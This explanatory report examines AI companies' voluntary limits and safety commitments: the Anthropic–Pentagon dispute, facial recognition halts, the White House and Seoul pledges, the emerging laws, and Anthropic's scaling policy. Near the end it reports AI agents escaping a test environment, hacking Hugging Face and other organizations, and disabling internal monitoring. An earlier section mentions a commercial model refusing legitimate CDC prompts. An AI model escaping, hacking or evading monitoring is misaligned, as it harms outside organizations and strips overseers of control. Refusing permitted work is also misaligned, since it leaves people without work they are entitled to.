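Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for the people running operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

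As an example, Michael told the court in his declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, an officer in an emergency might have had to wait for a private firm's permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

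The government also feared that Anthropic might build its private moral views into Claude as undisclosed guardrails, according to Lawfare. Guardrails did get in the way of some government work in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the refusals were malicious.

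Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the department, and says the two limits cover broad kinds of use and give Anthropic no say in particular operations. He also told Michael that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, which a customer is less likely to have.

Leaving the question to the law is also a problem because what counts as lawful military use depends partly on the department's own policies, which its leaders can rewrite without a vote in Congress. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore lets the customer set some of its own limits. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi considers the language highly unusual.

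The government's argument is a good reason to buy AI from another company. Anthropic accepted that and repeatedly offered to help the department switch. But the argument is a much weaker reason to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. As Notice & Comment points out, the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but it used a rarely invoked statute instead.

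Other parts of the government also did not treat Anthropic as a saboteur. According to press reports in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held that the defense secretary is responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

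### What the limits cost and whether they held

Anthropic lost business because of its refusal. Before Lin's first order, one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract dropped Claude for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the ban. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled Anthropic's government contracts, but government lawyers told Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

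Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made that estimate for a lawsuit, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. Still, Anthropic refused after Hegseth had spelled out the threat, which is strong evidence that it was willing to lose revenue to keep the two limits. It had already given up most of its other restrictions.

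OpenAI appears to have given up much less. It gained a classified contract whose limits mostly follow existing law, although it gave up work for the NSA and the chance to install its models on military devices.

The limits may not have blocked any use the military had planned. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, excluding these uses had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

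There is no public evidence that the military broke either company's terms, but a violation would probably not become public. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. The risk scores might help an auditor, but Anthropic does not have them. OpenAI's cleared staff can see more, but secrecy rules would limit what they could tell the public. Outsiders know Anthropic's terms in detail mainly because it sued, and they know OpenAI's from extracts that OpenAI selected.

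That leaves much of the checking to the department itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the Government Accountability Office found in October that the department's council on responsible AI had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, when Hegseth was demanding that Anthropic trust the department to stay within the law, seven of the department's ten authorized responsible-AI jobs were vacant.

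## The halts on selling facial recognition to police, 2020 to 2026

Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with other templates. One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person, such as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many matching searches a whole database for a likely match, which is how police identify a suspect from a photo.

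In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Civil rights groups had already warned that facial recognition software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Between June 8 and June 11, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a limit on their facial recognition business. Amazon and Microsoft excluded police as customers and IBM excluded a type of facial recognition product, whereas Google's 2018 weapons clause had excluded certain uses of AI.

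### What the three companies promised

| | IBM, June 8 | Amazon, June 10 | Microsoft, June 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Its facial recognition technology | Its facial recognition technology |
| Customer | All customers | Police | Police departments |
| Country | None named | None named | United States |
| Duration | No end date | One year | Until the condition is met |
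| Condition for ending | None | None, though Amazon hoped Congress would act within the year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made his announcement in a letter to Congress. He added that IBM would not condone the use of any company's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, according to Meyer's *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020). Some coverage overstated the promise. A headline reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020) omitted the words "general purpose" and added that IBM would stop research. IBM planned to keep supporting its existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

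Amazon announced its halt in a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is the company's service for analyzing images and video. Amazon exempted organizations that use it to find trafficking victims and missing children, but did not define "police".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in a video interview that the company would not sell facial recognition software to police. He also said that no US police departments were buying the software from Microsoft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the pledge did not require the company to end any sales when he announced it.

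Amazon probably gave up more than the other two companies. It had earlier helped government agencies from Oregon to Florida deploy Rekognition, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. Amazon also paused police use of the software, including by departments that already had it, whereas Microsoft promised only not to sell to police. But all three companies refused to tell BuzzFeed News which police departments had used their products, so outsiders can't tell what the pledges cost them.

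### IBM's contract with the Home Office

On June 28, 2023, IBM's British subsidiary signed a contract with the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, to run a national platform for matching fingerprints and faces. The award notice (Home Office, 2023) divides the work into five stages. The first two concern fingerprint searches for law enforcement. The third moves immigration records to the platform and installs a face-matching algorithm, the fourth adds passport and other records, and the fifth is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The notice put the contract's value at £65.7 million. The Home Office later corrected this to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*.

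IBM denied any conflict with its 2020 letter. Its spokesman told Wilding (*IBM promised to back off facial recognition*) that the company no longer offered general purpose facial recognition and the platform was not for mass surveillance. The platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from a database of photos and fingerprints, but it could not take in video, which a system usually needs to pick faces out of a crowd.

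Amnesty International's Matt Mahmoudi replied that no one-to-many use of the technology is compatible with human rights law. The Home Office platform is a one-to-many system, and IBM itself had asked the US government in September 2020 to restrict exports of such systems, which it described as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

Whether IBM broke its promise depends mainly on what it meant by "general purpose", a term it never defined. If the term means a standard product that any customer can buy, a system built for one ministry falls outside it, and IBM kept its word. IBM also may not be supplying the face-matching algorithm, because the platform hosts separate matching software. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) evaluates an algorithm from another company, Idemia.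 The ministry intends to use that algorithm in its new national facial matching service.

On that reading, though, the pledge would never have stopped IBM from building a custom system for a police force, even though Krishna's letter was about police systems. The contract fits the pledge's wording but is hard to reconcile with the reasons IBM gave. IBM's post containing the letter disappeared from its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot. The company was still citing its 2020 commitment in 2023, so it had not withdrawn the pledge.

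### Amazon and the FBI

Amazon extended its one-year halt indefinitely in May 2021, according to a statement from the ACLU (2021), a US civil liberties group that welcomed the decision. Congress had not passed the rules Amazon had hoped for, so the company could have resumed sales on schedule without breaking its promise. The extension is therefore better evidence of restraint than the original announcement.

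But by then, Amazon had written a narrower version of the halt into its service terms. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of those terms. The copy from June 24, 2020, two weeks after the announcement, did not mention the halt. The June 26 copy mentioned it but limited it to criminal investigations.

The May 2026 version of the terms for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bars "police departments" from using Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", except to find missing persons. The clause just before it requires any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses the feature in criminal investigations to have a trained person examine the evidence before acting on a match, and to publish a description of how it uses facial recognition. These requirements would make little sense if the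 halt covered every law enforcement agency, so Amazon seems to use "police departments" for a smaller group, although it has not published a definition.

In January 2024 reporters noticed that the Justice Department had disclosed an FBI project called Tyr that used Amazon's Rekognition software. The project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI planned to customize the software to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation, and that any suggestion the company had relaxed the halt was false. Its reply described the halt using the narrower wording of its service terms rather than the wording of its announcement.

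Amazon's reply could be accurate, because a customer can search images for guns without having permission to use the face functions. But neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI had access to those functions, which an access log would show.

The Justice Department's 2025 list of AI projects includes a US Marshals Service plan, still under consideration, to use Amazon's Rekognition to index prisoners' faces and check each new prisoner against them to avoid duplicate records. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* could not establish whether this would violate the halt, and AWS did not comment. Most readers of the 2020 announcement would have called this police use of facial recognition, but Amazon could answer, based on its service terms, that the Marshals are not a police department and that booking a prisoner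 is not a criminal investigation.

According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, former employee Charles Forrest alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement, which the company denies.

### Microsoft's sales pitches and later terms

A week after Microsoft's pledge, the ACLU released emails it obtained by suing the government. They show Microsoft trying to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a federal police agency, from 2017 to 2018. Microsoft staff demonstrated the software to DEA officials in Virginia and offered to work on a prototype. According to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, the DEA apparently had not bought the software by November 2018, partly because the FBI's use of facial recognition had drawn criticism. Microsoft would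 not say whether its new pledge covered federal agencies.

Microsoft had refused a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

Microsoft made its largest documented changes in June 2022 and applied them to all customers. New customers had to apply for access to facial recognition and state what they wanted it for, and existing customers had a year to get approval or lose access. Microsoft also withdrew features meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, except for some uses for people with disabilities. These changes are fairly easy to verify, because customers would notice losing a feature. But Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* attributes them to a new internal standard for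 AI, so they are weak evidence that the police pledge had any effect.

Microsoft made its 2020 pledge a contract term. According to its *Transparency Note*, anyone setting up the face service must agree that it will not be used "by or for" a US police department. Quartz reported that in May 2024 Microsoft added similar wording to the rules for its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft also forbids police worldwide to use real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings, which goes beyond the pledge.

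Microsoft's wording on federal agencies became clearer and more permissive. Smith had spoken of "police departments in the U.S." The company's 2025 code of conduct bars use by or for "a state or local police department in the United States", which does not cover the FBI or the DEA. Those agencies would still need Microsoft's approval. The approved government uses include identifying a criminal suspect who is already in custody, but not routine searches for unknown suspects.

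### Meta's shutdown and return

Meta's pledge concerned its own use of facial recognition. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down the Facebook system that recognized people in photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It said it might still use facial recognition for narrower purposes, such as helping users get back into locked accounts.

Earlier that year, a judge had approved a $650 million settlement of a lawsuit over the same system under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The risk of more lawsuits may explain the shutdown just as well as any wish to restrict the technology does. Users could see that the feature was gone but could not check whether Meta had deleted the templates. Meta also still had their photos and could use them to make new templates.

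In 2024 Meta began testing facial recognition again, to help people recover accounts and to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces. It has also licensed facial recognition from a company called ROC for a smart glasses project, according to a news item on the same page as Biometric Update's *UK awards $84.4M biometric platform tender to IBM*. None of this breaks Meta's 2021 promise, which was to close one system and delete one set of data, though that would probably not reassure people whom strangers could identify with the glasses.

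### How scope words decide what counts as a breach

The same search can be forbidden or allowed depending on who runs it and which company's terms apply:

| Use of one-to-many face search | Amazon's 2026 terms | Microsoft's current terms |
|---|---|---|
| City police look for an unknown suspect | Barred | Barred |
| City police look for a missing child | Allowed | Barred |
| A contractor looks for a suspect on behalf of city police | Unclear | Barred |
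| The FBI looks for an unknown suspect | Apparently allowed, with conditions | Outside the police ban, but not a routine approved use |
| British police look for an unknown suspect | Apparently barred | Outside the police ban, but not a routine approved use |

The word "police" is hard for a company to apply because sheriffs, border officers, prison staff and federal agents all do police work, and many of them do not belong to a police department. Microsoft's phrase "by or for" is better drafted than Amazon's terms, which mention only use "by" police departments, because it also covers a contractor who runs searches for the police.

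Microsoft's 2020 pledge covered only police in the United States. That limit is easy to apply, but it leaves out most of the world's police forces, so a sale to British police would not have fallen under the pledge. IBM and Amazon named no country, so their promises were broader as written, which is why their dealings in Britain became controversial.

"General purpose" is the weakest of these terms because it describes how a company packages a product, which the company controls. IBM could have avoided this problem by using the distinction it drew three months later and promising not to supply one-to-many matching to law enforcement. An outsider could then have checked the promise against the Home Office's notice in a few minutes.

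A company can have good reasons to narrow a pledge. Looking for a missing child is a sensible exception, and a short announcement has to be turned into terms that customers can follow. The problem is that Amazon kept describing its narrower pledge as the same promise. A company that narrows a pledge could publish the old and new wording together and explain the change.

### What police did instead

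Smith said Congress had to act because the country and its Black residents would not necessarily be better off if all the responsible companies left the market to others (Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*).

Other suppliers were already selling facial recognition to police when the three companies made their promises, as *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* reported that month. One was Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photos from websites without asking the people in them. By February 2020, more than 20 users connected with the DEA had run about 2,000 Clearview searches, according to BuzzFeed News. The US Marshals were still using Clearview in 2025.

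British police also had other suppliers. The police and the Home Office use algorithms from Cognitec, Idemia and NEC, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of vans with live facial recognition cameras from 10 to 50, Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reported.

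This shows that a police department that wanted facial recognition could still get it, but it does not prove that departments switched suppliers because of the pledges. Many had never used Amazon's or IBM's products, and there is no public count of departments that lost a product and bought another. Unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, Amazon and Microsoft did not control anything that others in their field needed.

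The pledges therefore probably limited the three companies' own involvement more than they limited police surveillance. They may have kept some departments from adding a cheap face search to a cloud service they already used, though nobody has measured this. They also did not ensure that police would choose more accurate software. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

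## The White House and Seoul safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Most of the leading AI companies signed two sets of safety promises at the request of governments. In July 2023 they made promises to the White House about testing, security and openness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each company agreed to publish by February 2025 a plan for handling severe risks. Both sets of promises covered how companies build and release AI models, whoever the customer is.

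The White House commitments restrained companies only loosely. Companies promised to test their models before release, for example, but did not promise to withhold a model that did badly. The Seoul commitments included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds.

### The eight White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. (The White House Accord of 2026 is a separate agreement.)

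Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, for their study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming: have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers | 3 |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 |
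| Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 |
| Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks | 4 |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 3 |

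The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Under that wording, a company behind the leaders could release new models without having to test them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI was a separate measure, and its repeal did not end the commitments. But nobody was assigned to check whether the companies complied, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything.

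### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. They gathered company documents by hand, used an AI search tool to find more, and judged each company mainly on its flagship model. Two of the four researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. All four then settled the disagreements.

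One indicator measured whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. The White House did not define "empowers". To pass, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI failed, and only Google and Inflection passed, with documents about safety checks before launch and the teams' power to block malicious actors.

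OpenAI still had the highest total, with 25 of the 30 points.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

These figures come from the published conference text, which gives the average as 53.3 percent in its results and 54 percent in its abstract. The preprint gives 52 percent. Adobe's score is probably a misprint for 50 percent, because the averages in the results require a higher score than the one printed.

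Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent. The higher figure cannot be right, because even if the other five companies had each passed two of the three indicators, the average would have been below 21 percent.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2 percent, but many passed only because they made no audio or image models. Every company also received a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did under agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

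The study could not measure whether the commitments had changed anything. The July 2023 signatories scored an average of 69 percent and the September group 44.6 percent, although both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, that group's high scores partly reflect work its companies would have done anyway.

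Four of the first signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, in the same month that they promised to share information. This is one sign of real change, but it's unclear from the timing whether the promise led to the forum or the companies had already planned both.

### What a disclosure score misses

A disclosure score misses compliance that companies kept private, and a company can earn points by describing its weight security well even if that security is poor. The totals also favor openness because seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only three cover weight security.

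Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, and that publishing every detail of its security could help thieves. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclosed, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had said they supported transparency. The method also lets each company raise its score by publishing more. For each indicator of model weight security, at least one company met it, so they think the others could probably disclose more without becoming less secure.

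This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not make a low score evidence of a broken promise. Apple's score of 13.3 percent shows that the company published very little, and it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

High scores can also mislead, because companies earned credit for helpful steps even when they were doing something else that worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children.

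*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Transformer's 2024 review of the first year, used evidence that the scoring excluded. OpenAI staff had told The Washington Post that the company squeezed safety testing of its new model, GPT-4o, into one week. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A company can earn a red-teaming point whether its testing is hurried or careful, so OpenAI's high score is compatible with this account.

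Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. For example, OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with the models themselves, but he thought the commitments were worded so vaguely that it arguably still complied. He also said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be an earlier step toward self-copying.

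### What companies told the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories of the White House commitments and of a separate accord on AI in elections, which 27 companies had signed in February 2024. It asked what specific actions they had taken, preferably listed by commitment. Most of the answers arrived in January 2025.

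The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) graded only the election accord, so it gives no second set of scores for the White House commitments. Twelve of the accord's 27 signatories replied. The report accepted the companies' claims without checking them. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) attributes about two-thirds of the "not met" ratings to companies that submitted no report.

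The Center also published the emails, which do cover the White House commitments. In its reply, Amazon (2025) describes extensive testing of its Nova models, work with outside firms on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and invisible watermarks in generated images and video. It explains how it encrypts customers' data but not how it protects its own model weights. Microsoft's emailed reply covers only the election accord.

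Google gave answers on all eight commitments. Some of the work it listed was new, such as a $10 million fund for safety research set up with other companies and philanthropists. But to show that it was helping with society's greatest challenges, it listed products such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, and an AI weather forecaster. Google would very likely have built these without a promise to the White House.

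Palantir pointed out that most of the commitments were written for companies that develop large AI models, which is not its main business. It cited a program it had started in 2019 as evidence that it rewarded outsiders for finding flaws. Palantir was therefore already doing what it promised in that part of its 2023 pledge.

Inflection's reply shows that a disclosure score can differ widely from a company's own account. Wang and colleagues had given it zero for protecting model weights. In January 2025, Inflection told the Center that it encrypted its weights and let only staff who had passed extra background checks handle them. No outsider has confirmed this, but if it is true, the zero understated Inflection's compliance. By contrast, Inflection had received a full score for marking AI-generated content, but it told the Center that it had no formal watermarking system.

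Inflection also wrote that it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, a year and a half after promising outside testing. Whether this broke the promise depends on which models the July 2023 version covered, since Inflection could argue that it had released nothing more powerful than the leading models of that time.

### The Seoul commitments and the deadline of February 2025

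Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

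Each company agreed to set a threshold above which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that threshold, and publish this as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold, which makes the Seoul promise a threshold commitment. But because each company set its own threshold, it could keep the promise by choosing one it did not expect to reach.

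The deadline was easier to check than the White House commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so they did not have to start one to meet the deadline. Google had launched a framework it called "exploratory" well before February 2025. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024, Cohere's to February 2025 and xAI's to August 20, 2025. xAI met the deadline only if the draft it had posted in time for the summit counts.

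The frameworks varied because each company chose which dangers to cover and how to test for them. Google's focused on severe harm from powerful model abilities, such as sophisticated hacking. California's legislature later concluded that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases, reproduces the passage.

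Companies also argued with their critics about when to publish safety reports on individual models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without one and published a first report about three weeks later, explaining that the March version was experimental. That August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The complaint was reasonable, because the public was already using the model and a safety report is most useful before people rely on a product. But the commitments did not say how soon after a release a report was due, so a breach is hard to prove.

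### How California and the European Union made some promises binding

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A provider can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet its duties under the Act.

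Together the two laws cover much of what the companies had promised:

| Promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test for severe dangers | The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Providers of the models with the greatest risks must test them and reduce those risks |
| Protect model weights | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | The same providers must secure their models |
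| Share information with governments | Report critical safety incidents, and report confidentially on risks from internal use | Report serious incidents, and supply documents on request |
| Publish reports on models | Publish a report by the time a new frontier model is released | Keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| Mark AI-generated content | Not covered | Put machine-readable marks in the content |

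California's timing rule would have mattered in the dispute over Gemini, because it requires a company to publish its report by the time it releases the model. Neither law itself requires companies to stop at the limits they have published, which was the strongest promise made at Seoul. But California does require a company to keep such a promise if it writes it into its framework.

SB 53 also does not require an outside evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a developer could therefore understate the dangers of models it uses only internally. The paper still considers the temptation weak, since regulators could use the written reports against a company whose claims proved false. That deterrent depends on someone discovering the false claims, which is difficult when the models never leave the company.

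*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report says California still needs to strengthen its ability to check them. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53.

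European regulators have broader powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have models withdrawn from the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a large company, that is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

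On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office asked additional questions of providers whose models pose the greatest risks. The companies had been free to answer the Brennan Center as they chose, or not at all, but the AI Office can penalize a company that gives it false information.

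### The first enforcement cases

The new laws soon faced a difficult case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 reports. Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised to share information with governments about dangerous abilities.

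California decided that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines most reportable incidents by death, injury or catastrophic risk, which probably explains the decision. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

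The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on other grounds. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without necessary safeguards, and that it made deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and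 published detailed technical and independent reports.

If Bonta's deception claim succeeds, companies could face legal penalties for deceptive voluntary safety promises even where SB 53 does not apply. The case could also discourage companies from disclosing safety problems, because some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

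In December, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

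## Anthropic's promise to pause at set danger levels, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others had followed by March 2026.

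### How the thresholds worked

The policy concerned catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

- Level 1 models obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. A program that only plays chess is an example.
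- Level 2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable, or add too little to a search engine, to be much help to an attacker. Anthropic put its own model of the time, Claude 2, at this level.
- Level 3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeed at half of a set of tasks that test for an early ability to copy themselves and operate without human help.
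- Level 4 and above had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to define level 4, and the tests that would warn of it, before it trained any level 3 model.

Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures in place before it trained a model of that level, and deployment measures in place before anyone used it. At level 3, the containment measures mostly protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic could deploy a level 3 model only if leading experts, after attacking it for probably dozens of hours on each topic, could not get it to give help that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

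A model becomes more capable during training, so it can pass a danger threshold between two tests. Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for its warning tests to trigger while the danger was still a sixfold increase away. If the danger would arrive at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the warning would come at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units would not trigger the warning, but it would be tested again by 39.6 units, still well below 60.

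If a test triggered and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

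Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This term is unusual, and it is sensible because a company that needs the income from its next model can hardly promise to delay it. But the policy did not specify how long a pause Anthropic should be able to afford.

### The officer, the trust and the first lapses

The policy put one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. The officer had to report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable, and point out any deficiencies. The board had to approve changes to the policy, but it only had to consult the trust about them.

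The trust was slow to gain power over the board. Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) cites a Time report that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

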